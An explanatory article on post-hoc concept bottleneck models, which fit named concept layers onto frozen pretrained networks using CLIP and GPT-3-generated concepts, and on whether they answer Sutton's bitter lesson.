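# Post-hoc concept bottlenecks on pretrained models as a reply to the bitter lesson

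## What is a concept bottleneck, and what does it mean to add one afterwards?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a neural network whose units each stand for something a person can name, such as a yellow belly on a bird or a bone spur on an x-ray. The model computes its final answer only from those units, so a person can look at their scores to see why it gave that answer. In the original design, engineers train the whole network with this layer in place. To make a post-hoc concept bottleneck, they take a network that has already been trained, leave it unchanged, and fit a small layer of named concepts on top. Besides helping to explain answers, the post-hoc version suggests a reply to the "bitter lesson", the claim that general methods that use more computation eventually outperform built-in human knowledge.

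### The pretrained network

A neural network turns an input into an answer through a chain of layers. For an image, the input is a grid of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over many examples, until the output of the last layer agrees with the answers in the training data.

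Nobody specifies what a deep network's intermediate activations should stand for. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes how computer vision experts used to write code to convert raw pixels into higher-level features, and models learned only from those features. From around 2010, deep networks trained on the pixels directly, and the features emerged in training. Accuracy on standard benchmarks rose sharply, but a given activation no longer had to correspond to anything a person would recognise.

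Training a large network from scratch for every new task would be wasteful, and many tasks have too little data for it. Developers therefore usually pretrain a network once on a broad task, often one of no interest in itself, and then adapt it to the tasks they care about. If the broad task needs no human labels, the training data can grow very large. The standard example is guessing a missing word in a sentence, since the text itself contains the right answer. Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. They say such models are possible because earlier learning can be reused, and powerful because of scale, which comes from better hardware, an architecture that exploits it, and far more data.

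Linear probing adapts a pretrained network with very little computation. An engineer freezes the network, so its weights no longer change, and trains only a linear classifier on the activations from one of its last layers. For each possible answer, the classifier computes a weighted sum of the activations, and it picks the answer with the highest sum. The frozen network is called the backbone. Linear probing is a natural baseline for other methods that use the same backbone, and *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), which introduced the post-hoc version, used it that way on several datasets. It explains very little, though, because the activations have no names, so a reader can't tell what a weight of 0.8 on activation number 417 means.

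### From bird attributes to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues gave the design its present name and form in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). They did not claim the basic idea as new, since researchers had built face and animal recognisers on human-chosen attributes in 2009. Networks trained to go straight from pixels to answers soon became more accurate than those recognisers. Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a modern network could base its answers on such attributes and still match the accuracy of networks trained without them.

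Their main example is identifying birds. The input is a photograph and the answer is one of 200 species. Between the two sits a layer of 112 units, one for each attribute in a fixed list that covers things like wing colour and beak shape. That list is the concept set. The network first computes a score for each attribute, and a single linear layer then computes the species from the 112 scores. To convert an ordinary network into this form, they resize one of its layers to have as many units as there are concepts, and add a term to the quantity that training minimises:

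total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures how wrong the predicted species is. The concept loss measures how far the attribute scores are from the human labels, summed over all attributes. λ sets the balance between them. When λ is close to zero, the attribute labels have almost no effect, and the result is an ordinary network with a narrow layer. When λ is very large, the network in effect learns the attributes first and the species afterwards. Koh and colleagues also trained the two halves separately, training the species layer on either the true attributes or the predicted ones.

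A user of a concept bottleneck model can see which attributes the model has detected. She can also change a concept score by hand, either to correct it or to see how it affects the answer, which the literature calls an intervention. Koh and colleagues describe a radiologist who notices that the model has mistaken an image artefact for a bone spur and changes that score. In a simulation on knee x-rays, where the task was to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten concept scores with their true values cut the typical error (the root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset's own labels, so the experiment does not show how well working doctors would do. An intervention also changes only the score inside the model, so it does not show what would happen if the knee itself changed.

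In one experiment, the bottleneck also reduced errors when image backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. An ordinary network got the species wrong 63 per cent of the time, and the bottleneck models about 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share any given attribute, so an attribute detector is trained on many backgrounds and is less likely to rely on one. Koh and colleagues call it a toy experiment and do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to give the same protection.

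### What the original design cost

Every training image for a concept bottleneck like this needs a label for the answer and another for each concept, and few datasets have both. The bird dataset does, with 312 attributes per photograph, but each annotation came from a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds, and workers were inconsistent about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues dealt with the noise by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data were labelled as having black wings, all crows were given that label. They then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112. The label on a particular photograph therefore describes the species, and can be false of the bird in the picture.

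The effect on accuracy was mixed. On birds, the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 19.9 per cent of the test photographs, against 17.5 per cent for a standard network, and training the halves separately raised the error rate to about 24 per cent. On the knee x-rays, the joint bottleneck did slightly better than the standard network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441. Radiologists define the arthritis grade partly by the concepts in the bottleneck, so one would expect the design to do well on this kind of task. Two years later, Yuksekgonul and colleagues still judged that concept bottlenecks often fail to match the accuracy of an unrestricted network. They named this and the need for dense labels as main obstacles to using them.

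In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 works on concept bottlenecks, including two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. They still list the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability as a central challenge, and they say that full concept annotation is rarely available in practice. They trace the trade-off to the architecture's assumption that the input provides no further information about the answer once the concept scores are known. If the concept set omits information the task needs, either accuracy falls or the scores carry that information in an unlabelled form.

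Researchers call a concept set complete to the degree that it contains the information needed. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned this into a number for a given trained model:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concept scores − chance) / (accuracy of the original model − chance)

Yeh and colleagues find the best accuracy the scores allow by training a small network to turn them back into activations, then running the remaining layers of the original model on the result. Suppose the original model is right 90 per cent of the time, guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time, and the concept scores allow 70 per cent. Completeness is then (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. It is a property of the whole set of concepts and can't be calculated by adding up a contribution from each one. Yeh and colleagues illustrate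 this with a model that reports whether an odd number of independent on-off features are on, where each feature has an even chance of being on. With all the features as concepts, completeness is 1. Removing any one of them lowers it to 0, because the remaining features predict the model's output no better than guessing.

### Adding the layer to a finished model

A post-hoc bottleneck keeps the step from concepts to answer and gives up training the network around it. The notation here follows Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. The frozen backbone f takes an input x and returns d activations. The concept projection π turns those d activations into K concept scores, where K is the size of the concept set and typically much smaller than d. The head h turns the K scores into an answer. The whole model is therefore

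h(π(f(x)))

and only π and h are new. Fitting them takes some source of concept examples, which can be a different dataset or even text, and the backbone never has to see a concept label.

Both new parts are usually linear. The projection is then a table of weights with K rows and d columns, where each row is a direction in activation space meant to match one concept. The head is a second table with one row per possible answer and K columns. Multiplying the two tables gives a single linear classifier on the original activations. A fully linear bottleneck can therefore represent only classifiers that linear probing could also represent, and it can represent fewer of them if K is smaller than both d and the number of possible answers. Any appeal it has must come from the names attached to the K concept scores.

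Before post-hoc bottlenecks, researchers trained probes, small classifiers that predict a concept from a finished network's activations, to find out what the network represents. Koh and colleagues tried this on their standard bird network and got an average concept error of 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent for a bottleneck trained to predict the concepts. They also objected that probes give no way to intervene, because changing a probe's output doesn't affect how the network computes its answer. A post-hoc bottleneck does allow intervention, since its head receives only the concept scores and changing a score can change the answer. But the accuracy problem remains, because the projection still has to find its concepts in a network that nobody trained to represent them.

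Yuksekgonul and colleagues also proposed correcting the model by editing the new head, which Koh and colleagues did not study. Removing the weight that links a misleading concept to an answer, for instance, changes the model's behaviour on every later input, whereas an intervention alters one score for one input.

### Images and words in one space

Many post-hoc methods depend on CLIP, a pretrained model described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021). OpenAI trained it on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP has two networks. One converts an image into a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow, and the other converts a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a very large batch of N pairs (N = 32,768) and compares every image with every text by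 cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. After training, the vectors for a photograph of a zebra and the words "a photo of a zebra" are close together. To classify an image without further training, one converts the names of the candidate classes into vectors and picks the one nearest the image's vector.

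The same method works for concepts. CLIP turns the word "stripes" into a vector, and that vector's similarity to an image's vector can serve as a score for stripes, with no need for labelled pictures of striped things. If the backbone is CLIP's own image network, the text vector can be used directly in the projection π. For other backbones, CLIP's similarity scores can replace human labels when fitting π, and are then called surrogate labels. Yuksekgonul and colleagues caution that CLIP is less reliable on specialised concepts, such as the blue-whitish veil that dermatologists look for in a melanoma.

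### The recurring datasets

Most of the experiments on post-hoc bottlenecks use a handful of image collections:

- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of everyday things in 10 and 100 categories, without concept labels.
- CUB, the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, is the collection in the example above, with 11,788 photographs of 200 species and attribute labels for each.
- ImageNet has 1,000 categories and 1.28 million training images, and many backbones learned their features from it.
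- Elements is a synthetic set of simple coloured and textured shapes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, designed it so that the experimenter controls the colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position of every object, which means that the true concepts are known exactly.

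## Why would the bitter lesson count against concept bottlenecks, and what is the reply?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that use more computation eventually beat methods that draw on researchers' own knowledge of a problem, and by a wide margin. A concept bottleneck puts human knowledge in the middle of a model, so it looks like another case of the mistake he describes.

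### Sutton's argument

Sutton's reason is that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially. Most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case building in what they know about chess or speech is one of the few ways to do better. But in only slightly more time than a typical research project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others. Sutton accepts that researchers could in principle combine built-in knowledge with methods that scale. He thinks that in practice, though, they have limited time and become committed to one approach, and that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it harder to scale.

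He gives four cases:

- **Chess.** The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. Most computer chess researchers had been working on methods that used human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about 20 years later, when search was joined by self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.
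- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Deep learning later used even less human knowledge and did better still.
- **Vision.** Researchers used to look for edges, for simple solid shapes, or for SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. Deep networks replaced all of these, and kept only convolution (applying the same small filter across the whole image) and a few built-in invariances.

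In each case, Sutton says, built-in knowledge helped at first and pleased the researchers, but then progress levelled off, and the breakthrough came from scaling up search and learning. He also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to describe how a mind represents space or objects, and build in only the methods that can discover those representations.

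Sutton's argument is entirely about capability, such as which program wins the game or recognises more of the words. He doesn't discuss whether people can understand how a system reaches its answers. Someone could accept everything in the essay and still prefer a less accurate model for reading x-rays because a radiologist can check its work. But the lesson still matters to that person. If the accuracy gap grows with every generation of hardware, fewer hospitals will accept the less accurate model. And if the contents of minds are as complex as Sutton says, a list of a few hundred names may be a poor description of what a capable network has learned. Sutton doesn't apply this point to interpretability, but it would threaten a concept bottleneck's legibility as well as its accuracy.

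### The case against hand-specified concepts

Vision is the closest of Sutton's cases to the original concept bottleneck, but engineers wrote the code that computed vision features such as SIFT. In a concept bottleneck, the network learns from examples how to detect an attribute such as a yellow belly, and people supply only the list of attributes and the labels. Any objection based on the bitter lesson therefore has to be about the list and the labels.

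Someone fixes the list of concepts before training, and it doesn't grow when the network gets larger or sees more data. An unrestricted network can start to use a distinction that nobody thought of, such as the spacing of bars on a tail, but a bottleneck with 112 attributes can't add a 113th. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) raised the concern early on that forcing a rich input through a narrow layer might discard information that the experts' concepts don't cover. Automation has not removed the problem. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), methods that need no human annotation still draw on a large static pool of concepts and use the same vocabulary for every image, regardless of difficulty. It proposes building the vocabulary by search instead. In each round, an algorithm finds the images with the highest error and adds concepts for the parts of those images that the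 original model uses and the current concepts miss.

The labels are a problem because human labour doesn't get cheaper the way computation does. Even the small bird dataset needed about 3.7 million attribute labels. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used 4,505 concepts for ImageNet. Labelling every training image by hand for each concept would take nearly 5.8 billion labels, or more than 180 years of continuous work at one second per label. Medical concepts also need expert annotators, and *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) notes that expert annotations are expensive and seldom available.

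The fixed list also puts a ceiling on accuracy. Suppose the concept scores are exactly right and contain nothing except the named concepts. Then the best accuracy that any head can reach is

Σ P(c) × max P(y | c)

where the sum runs over every pattern c of concept values, and the maximum is over the possible answers y. In words, the best the head can do is to give the most likely answer for each pattern. If two equally common bird species have the same values on all 112 attributes, the head will get half of those birds wrong. A larger network and more photographs would improve the detection of each attribute but leave this error where it is. That is how the levelling-off in Sutton's pattern would show up in a concept bottleneck.

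How much a bottleneck limits accuracy depends on the task. Koh and colleagues found no trade-off between concept accuracy and answer accuracy in either of their two tasks. On the knee x-rays, a bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the data did about as well as a standard network trained on all of it. This is good evidence that the right concepts can reduce the data a model needs, but weak evidence against Sutton, who agrees that built-in knowledge helps at first. We also can't tell from an experiment on one modest dataset what will happen after another decade of growth in computation.

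### The reply in four premises

Post-hoc bottlenecks suggest a way out: apply the general method first, at whatever scale is affordable, and bring in the human concepts only when the capability is already there. No paper seems to set this out as a reply to Sutton. What follows is a reconstruction from claims in the literature on post-hoc and label-free bottlenecks, where the stated aims are to avoid the cost of labels and the loss of accuracy. The argument needs four premises:

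1. A model's capability comes from general pretraining, without any named concepts.
2. A concept layer fitted afterwards keeps that capability.
3. Nobody has to specify the concept set by hand.
4. The named concepts still constrain what the model does.

If all four premises are true, a developer can have the accuracy of a scaled-up model and reasons that people can read, and the bitter lesson gives no grounds to object. Without the last premise, the developer would have an accurate model with labels that might mean nothing.

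The claim about pretraining is close to Sutton's own view, since pretraining is learning that improves with more computation. But pretraining doesn't necessarily make a model's features easy to interpret, so concepts may have to be added afterwards. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared how well people could interpret the features of different vision models. Foundation models, including CLIP and the DINO models (which learn from images alone), were less interpretable than networks of the same size trained on labelled categories. Across the benchmarks, a model's capability did not correlate with its interpretability. This supports the reply in part, because it suggests that capable models don't have to be opaque. But a post-hoc layer still has to find its named concepts in backbones whose features people find harder to interpret.

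Yuksekgonul and colleagues make the strongest claim about keeping capability, saying they can turn any neural network into a concept bottleneck "without sacrificing model performance". On CIFAR-100, however, their concept layer alone fell well short of the original model, and they recovered most of the loss by adding a residual path, a direct route from the backbone to the answer that bypasses the concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues claim to preserve accuracy without such a path, and they criticised the earlier method for often being much less accurate when it lacks one.

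In *Language in a Bottle*, Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) come closest to stating the whole reply. They claim to build bottlenecks about as accurate as black boxes without specifying any concepts by hand. Their comparison with linear probing looks a lot like Sutton's pattern, in that the concepts helped most when data was scarce. With one labelled image per class, their bottleneck averaged 63 per cent accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 52 per cent for the probe. At four images per class the two were about level, and with all the training data the probe was ahead by 87 per cent to 86. That final gap of less than two percentage points is much smaller than the ones in Sutton's historical cases. However, the comparison varies the amount of labelled data and keeps the backbone fixed, so it can't show whether the gap would grow with larger backbones.

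Yang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues both asked the language model GPT-3 to propose concepts for each class, and used CLIP to connect them to images. This removes most of the human labour but may also reduce quality. Debole and colleagues found that labels from vision-language models can differ considerably from expert annotations, even when experts write the descriptions of the concepts. Knab and colleagues remark that such methods may just replace the assumption that annotations exist with the assumption that a suitable foundation model exists. A specialised field may lack both the annotations and the model.

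Automation also doesn't answer Sutton's point about complexity, because people still have to understand the concepts on the list, whoever writes it. Oikarinen and colleagues delete every proposed concept longer than 30 characters to keep the concepts simple. If the backbone relies on a distinction that takes a paragraph to explain, or that can't be described in words, a better language model won't help, because the limit is what readers can understand. The third premise therefore answers the objection about the cost of labels much better than the one about a fixed vocabulary.

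### What it means for concepts to constrain a model

Yuksekgonul and colleagues say a concept bottleneck constrains the model to rely only on a set of concepts. That description could refer to three different properties, and a post-hoc layer relates to each differently.

An *output constraint* means that the model computes its answer only from the concept scores. Two images with identical scores must get identical answers, whatever else is in them. A post-hoc bottleneck has this property by construction, as long as it has no residual path. With one, the model becomes

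h(π(f(x))) + r(f(x))

where h, π and f are the head, the concept projection and the backbone as before, and r is a second classifier that reads the backbone's activations directly. Now two images with the same concept scores can get different answers. Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that r mostly corrects mistakes, but they accept that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. Yang and colleagues object that adding it in effect averages a concept bottleneck with an ordinary black box, which undermines the interpretability.

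An *information constraint* means that the scores carry no information beyond the named concepts. The output constraint doesn't guarantee this, because a score can take many values and so can encode more than the concept it is named for. Suppose the head has to tell apart two species that both have yellow bellies, and the yellow-belly score happens to be 0.7 for one species and 0.9 for the other. The head can separate them perfectly with a threshold of 0.8, using only the yellow-belly score, even though having a yellow belly doesn't distinguish the birds. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) makes the same general point, that a concept layer does not guarantee that the representation captures only the intended concepts. It proposes replacing the scores with written captions and training a separate text classifier on those.

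Researchers can test the information constraint where they know the true concepts. Among photographs of birds that share all the listed attributes, the scores should not help predict the species, and if they do, there is leakage. The test also clears up an ambiguity in the assumption that the input x adds nothing about the answer y once the concepts c are known, which Knab and colleagues write as y ⊥ x | c. Every bottleneck without a residual path satisfies this automatically if c means the model's own scores and y means its own answer, but a leaky model violates it if c means the true concepts in the image. Showing that the assumption holds in the first sense therefore doesn't show that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

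An *internal constraint* means that the backbone's own computation runs through the named concepts. A post-hoc layer cannot impose this, because the backbone is frozen and produces the same activations with or without the layer. Some backbones may already work through some of the concepts, and the layer could then help to reveal this, but it can't cause it. In the bird experiment, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used a backbone already trained to recognise the 200 species. Such a network might identify a crow by its overall shape, and the projection might then report black wings because crows have black wings. Anyone reading the concept scores would see the reasoning in reverse, from black wings to crow. Debole and colleagues accept a division of this kind for concept bottlenecks in general, calling the part that extracts the concepts a black box and only the final layer a white box.

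The fourth premise is therefore true but weak if it refers to the output constraint, and false if it means that the new layer imposes an internal constraint. The reply depends mainly on the information constraint. If each score carries only the information its concept name describes, a user learns something about why the model gave its answer, even though the backbone stays opaque. Otherwise, the list of concepts can mislead the user more than no explanation would, because it looks like a complete account of the decision.

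### Whether interpretability is on the wrong side of the lesson

Some researchers deny that the bitter lesson counts against interpretability. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that methods informed by interpretability need not be highly customised, which is the premise behind the claim that they will lose to simple methods at scale. His example is positional encoding, the way a language model represents word order. Researchers studied what these models had learned, identified the limits of encodings based on absolute position, and developed schemes that scaled better and helped make today's very long inputs possible. Potts stresses that this work required no human priors about how to encode knowledge.

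The example shows that studying a network can lead to a more general method. It gives weaker support to concept bottlenecks, because a list of named concepts is a human prior. Potts's argument covers the procedure for building a post-hoc bottleneck, which is much the same for birds, skin lesions and street scenes, but not the vocabulary that the procedure produces.

In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (early 2026), Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, proposes using them during training. If a training text contains correct arithmetic written in the style of a pirate, ordinary training teaches the model both the arithmetic and the style. Goodfire wants to break the update to the model's weights into parts with recognisable meanings, then keep the arithmetic and discard the style. The company says it has no interest in hard-wiring preconceptions into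 models, and that its approach is consistent with the bitter lesson because it puts more computation into training. Goodfire is arguing for its own research programme, and it admits that the techniques are at an early stage. Steinhardt makes a similar claim about the bitter lesson for *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, in which one model learns to produce concept lists that help another answer questions. Guide Labs, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), goes further and trains named concepts into the model from the start.

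Goodfire also reports that if developers simply block the direction in activation space that corresponds to pirate speech during training, while the data still rewards pirate speech, the model learns another way to represent it. A frozen backbone can't adapt like this because its weights don't change, which is an advantage of adding concepts after training rather than during it. The advantage is limited because the head is still trained to get the right answers and will use any extra information in the concept scores.

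### Sutton's remark about language models

Sutton has doubts about treating large language models as the best confirmation of the bitter lesson, as many people do. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel told him that people had used the essay to justify scaling these models up. Sutton agreed that they use massive computation, but added that "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them eventually, which would be another instance of the lesson. Rogers (2026), in slides for the machine-learning conference ICLR, pairs Sutton's remark about human knowledge with the question of whether language models succeed because they do without it. She also asks why scaling needs more data as well if computation is the solution, and why developers adjust the mix of data to suit benchmarks.

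The remark makes it hard to read the lesson as a rule against all human knowledge, because language models are full of such knowledge and improved enormously with scale. The evidence better fits a narrower reading, in which knowledge that researchers specify by hand stops helping as computation grows, but a general method can keep benefiting from what it absorbs from data for as long as the data lasts. On this reading the remark supports the reply, because a label-free bottleneck gets its vocabulary from a language model and its labels from CLIP, both of which learned from human writing. The remark also gives a reason to expect that such backbones contain human concepts that a projection can find.

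But the remark also makes the first premise less secure. If Sutton is right that systems trained on experience will take over, the most capable future backbones may have learned much less from human descriptions, and methods that depend on matching images to words may find fewer of the named concepts in them. The reply would then work for only one generation of models. This is still a prediction, though, and in the same interview Sutton called the lesson an empirical observation about a particular 70-year period that need not hold for the next 70.

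Patel also asked why developers shouldn't start with human knowledge and scale up from there. Sutton said that this didn't have to be bad but always had been in practice, and he speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach. A post-hoc bottleneck starts with the general method and adds the human concepts last, so developers have much less to get locked into. When a better backbone arrives, they can discard the old concept layer and fit a new one. For Oikarinen and colleagues, a full training run took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on dataset size.

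## How is a concept layer fitted to a finished model, and who chooses the concepts?

Fitting a concept layer to a frozen backbone requires a list of concept names, a direction in activation space for each name, and a head that turns the resulting scores into an answer. The head is easy to fit because it is usually a linear classifier trained on the task's labels. The published methods differ mainly in where the names and directions come from. Between 2022 and 2026, researchers increasingly used other models to produce them.

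### Concept vectors from pictures or from words

To find a direction for a concept such as stripes, Yuksekgonul and colleagues collect 50 pictures that show stripes and 50 that don't, and run them all through the backbone. They then train a linear support vector machine (SVM) on the outputs. An SVM is a classifier that finds the flat boundary with the widest gap between two groups of points. The concept vector, c, is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the pictures with stripes.

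For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used images of 170 concepts from Broden, a separate collection of labelled images. The concepts include objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. For skin lesions, they took eight concepts from a separate dermatology dataset. They used the task's own training photographs only for the birds, where 50 pairs for each of 112 attributes required 11,200 labels. A bottleneck trained in the original way on the same frozen backbone needed about 20 times as many labels to do as well.

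If the backbone is CLIP, a word's text vector can serve as the concept vector, so no pictures are needed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts that links "cat" to "whiskers" and "truck" to "bumper". They looked up each class name and kept every term connected to it by one of five relations: "has a", "is a", "part of", "has property" and "made of". This gave 206 concepts for CIFAR-10 and 527 for CIFAR-100.

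With either kind of concept vector, the score of a concept for an input x is

score = ⟨f(x), c⟩ / ‖c‖²

The top line is the dot product of the activations and the concept vector, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The bottom line is the squared length of the concept vector. The head then computes a weighted sum of the scores for each class. To train it, Yuksekgonul and colleagues keep the concept vectors fixed and minimise

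task loss + λ/(K × M) × [α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²]

where K is the number of concepts, M the number of classes and w the head's weights. The part in square brackets is the elastic-net penalty. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of their squares. With α = 0.99, nearly all the emphasis is on the absolute values. That term charges the same for each unit of weight however small the weight already is, so weights that barely improve the predictions go all the way to zero. A person reading the model then has fewer concepts to look at for each class.

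### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a backbone produces only three activations, and for a certain photograph they are (2, 1, 0). There are two concepts, "stripes" with the vector (1, 0, 0) and "hooves" with the vector (1, 1, 0). The scores are

stripes = (2×1 + 1×0 + 0×0) / 1 = 2

hooves = (2×1 + 1×1 + 0×0) / 2 = 1.5

Let the head choose between zebra and horse with these weights:

zebra = 1 × stripes + 0.5 × hooves = 2 + 0.75 = 2.75

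horse = −0.5 × stripes + 1 × hooves = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5

The model answers "zebra", and the softmax function, the usual way to convert such totals into probabilities, gives that answer about 90 per cent. A user can see that stripes contributed 2 of zebra's 2.75 points. If she sets the stripes score to 0, the totals become 0.75 for zebra and 1.5 for horse, and the answer changes to "horse". The absolute values of the four weights add up to 3 and their squares add up to 2.5, so the bracket in the penalty is 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 2.5, or 2.995.

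An incomplete concept set loses information. Here, neither concept vector uses the third activation, so whatever the backbone stores there has no effect on the answer, even if the task needs it.

The two concept vectors also overlap. If the first activation rises by 1, the stripes score rises by 1 and the hooves score by 0.5, even though the animal's feet may look the same. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe their scores as a projection onto the space that the concept vectors span, but each score is calculated separately. Multiplying each vector by its score and adding the results gives the projected activations only if the vectors are at right angles. In this example, one copy of each vector adds up to (2, 1, 0), but the scores are 2 and 1.5.

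### Prompting a language model for the list

ConceptNet works for common single words but poorly for specialised names. When Oikarinen and colleagues used it to build a bottleneck for the 200 bird species, accuracy was 2.19 per cent, because the database has nothing useful on a name like "Groove billed Ani". The same procedure reached 74.31 per cent with concepts from GPT-3. On their other four datasets, accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points higher with GPT-3's concepts.

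Oikarinen and colleagues sent GPT-3 three requests for each class: the most important features for recognising it, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. Each request followed two worked examples, which for features were a goldfish and a beer glass. For a scuba diver, GPT-3's list of features included flippers, a wet suit and a diving tank. The researchers ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers, though for the birds they used only the prompt about features.

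The pooled list is noisy, so they pass it through five filters. For the first four they need only the text and CLIP, while the fifth has to wait until they have trained the concept projection. In one run on CIFAR-10, the filters cut 177 concepts to 142:

| Filter | A concept goes if | Examples removed | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
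| Too close to a class name | text similarity is above 0.85 | "a cat", "vehicle", "truck driver" | 164 |
| Too close to another concept | text similarity is above 0.9 | "4 wheels", "the ocean" | 154 |
| Not present in the images | its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
| Poorly learned | its unit matches CLIP's scores by less than 0.45 | "a wheel", "a bed", "a coffee mug" | 142 |

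The last two filters remove concepts that CLIP or the projection fails to detect, even if the images contain them. CIFAR-10 includes horses, deer, cars and trucks, so its images surely show legs and wheels. But the photographs are tiny, and Oikarinen and colleagues say that CLIP's scores on them tend to be low.

The next step is to train the projection, and it works with any backbone. CLIP first gives every training image a score for every concept. Oikarinen and colleagues then start from random projection weights and adjust them until the scores of each unit, taken across all the training images, follow CLIP's scores for the matching concept. They measure the match by

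sim = cosine similarity of q³ and p³

where q is the list of the unit's scores and p the list of CLIP's scores. They first rescale both lists to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then cube every entry. An image three standard deviations above the mean becomes 27, while an image one standard deviation above stays at 1. The match therefore depends mostly on the images where the concept is strongest. The projection can only learn what CLIP's scores contain, including their errors.

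The head has the same elastic-net penalty, again with α = 0.99. Oikarinen and colleagues choose λ so that each class keeps 25 to 35 non-zero weights, a level at which they found decisions still interpretable and accuracy still good. Depending on the dataset, that is 0.7 to 15 per cent of the head's weights.

### Selecting and grounding the concepts

In their method, LaBo, Yang and colleagues generate far more text than they need and then search it for a good subset. They prompt GPT-3 with five templates about a class's looks, appearance, colour, pattern and shape, and collect 500 sentences per class. This took about five minutes and cost about 20 US cents per class. They then use T5, a smaller language model trained on 500 sentences they split by hand, to split the sentences into short concepts. For example, "The hen is brown and has a white chest" becomes "brown" and "white chest". They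 also delete class names from the concepts or replace them with a general word, so "leaves of the orange dahlia" becomes "leaves of the flower".

For each class, they look for a subset C of the candidates S that makes this quantity large:

F(C) = α × Σ D(c) + β × Σ max φ(c₁, c₂)

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts and rewards those that are associated with few classes. To compute D(c), Yang and colleagues average CLIP's score for the concept over each class's training images, turn the averages into shares that add up to 1, and take the negative entropy of the shares. With only two classes, a concept split evenly between them gets D = −0.69, and one split 90 to 10 gets a better score of −0.33. The second sum adds up the similarity φ between each candidate c₁ in S and the closest chosen concept c₂, which rewards a subset that covers the range of candidates without repetition. The researchers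 tune the weights α and β for each dataset (this α is unrelated to the one in the elastic-net penalty).

F has diminishing returns, meaning that a concept adds less when the subset already contains more, so an algorithm that always adds the concept that raises F most is guaranteed to find a subset whose F is within a constant factor of the maximum. By default, the algorithm stops at 50 concepts per class, or 50,000 for ImageNet. The search helps most when data is scarce. With one labelled image per class, average accuracy over 11 datasets was 63.0 per cent with the selected concepts and 59.2 per cent with concepts picked at random. With all the training data, it was 85.7 per cent with selected concepts and 85.1 per cent with random ones.

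Yang and colleagues don't train a projection, because their concept score is just the dot product of CLIP's image vector and text vector. They use a softmax function to make all the head's weights positive. Oikarinen and colleagues allow negative weights, and in one of their examples the lack of a rosy breast counts in favour of a red-headed woodpecker. Yang and colleagues also start training with higher weights between each class and the concepts that GPT-3 proposed for it, so the language model influences the head as well as the list of concepts.

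*VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) ties concepts to places in the image. It uses an object detector that takes a phrase such as "red beak" and draws a box around the matching part of the image if it finds one. These detections replace CLIP's whole-image similarities as concept labels.

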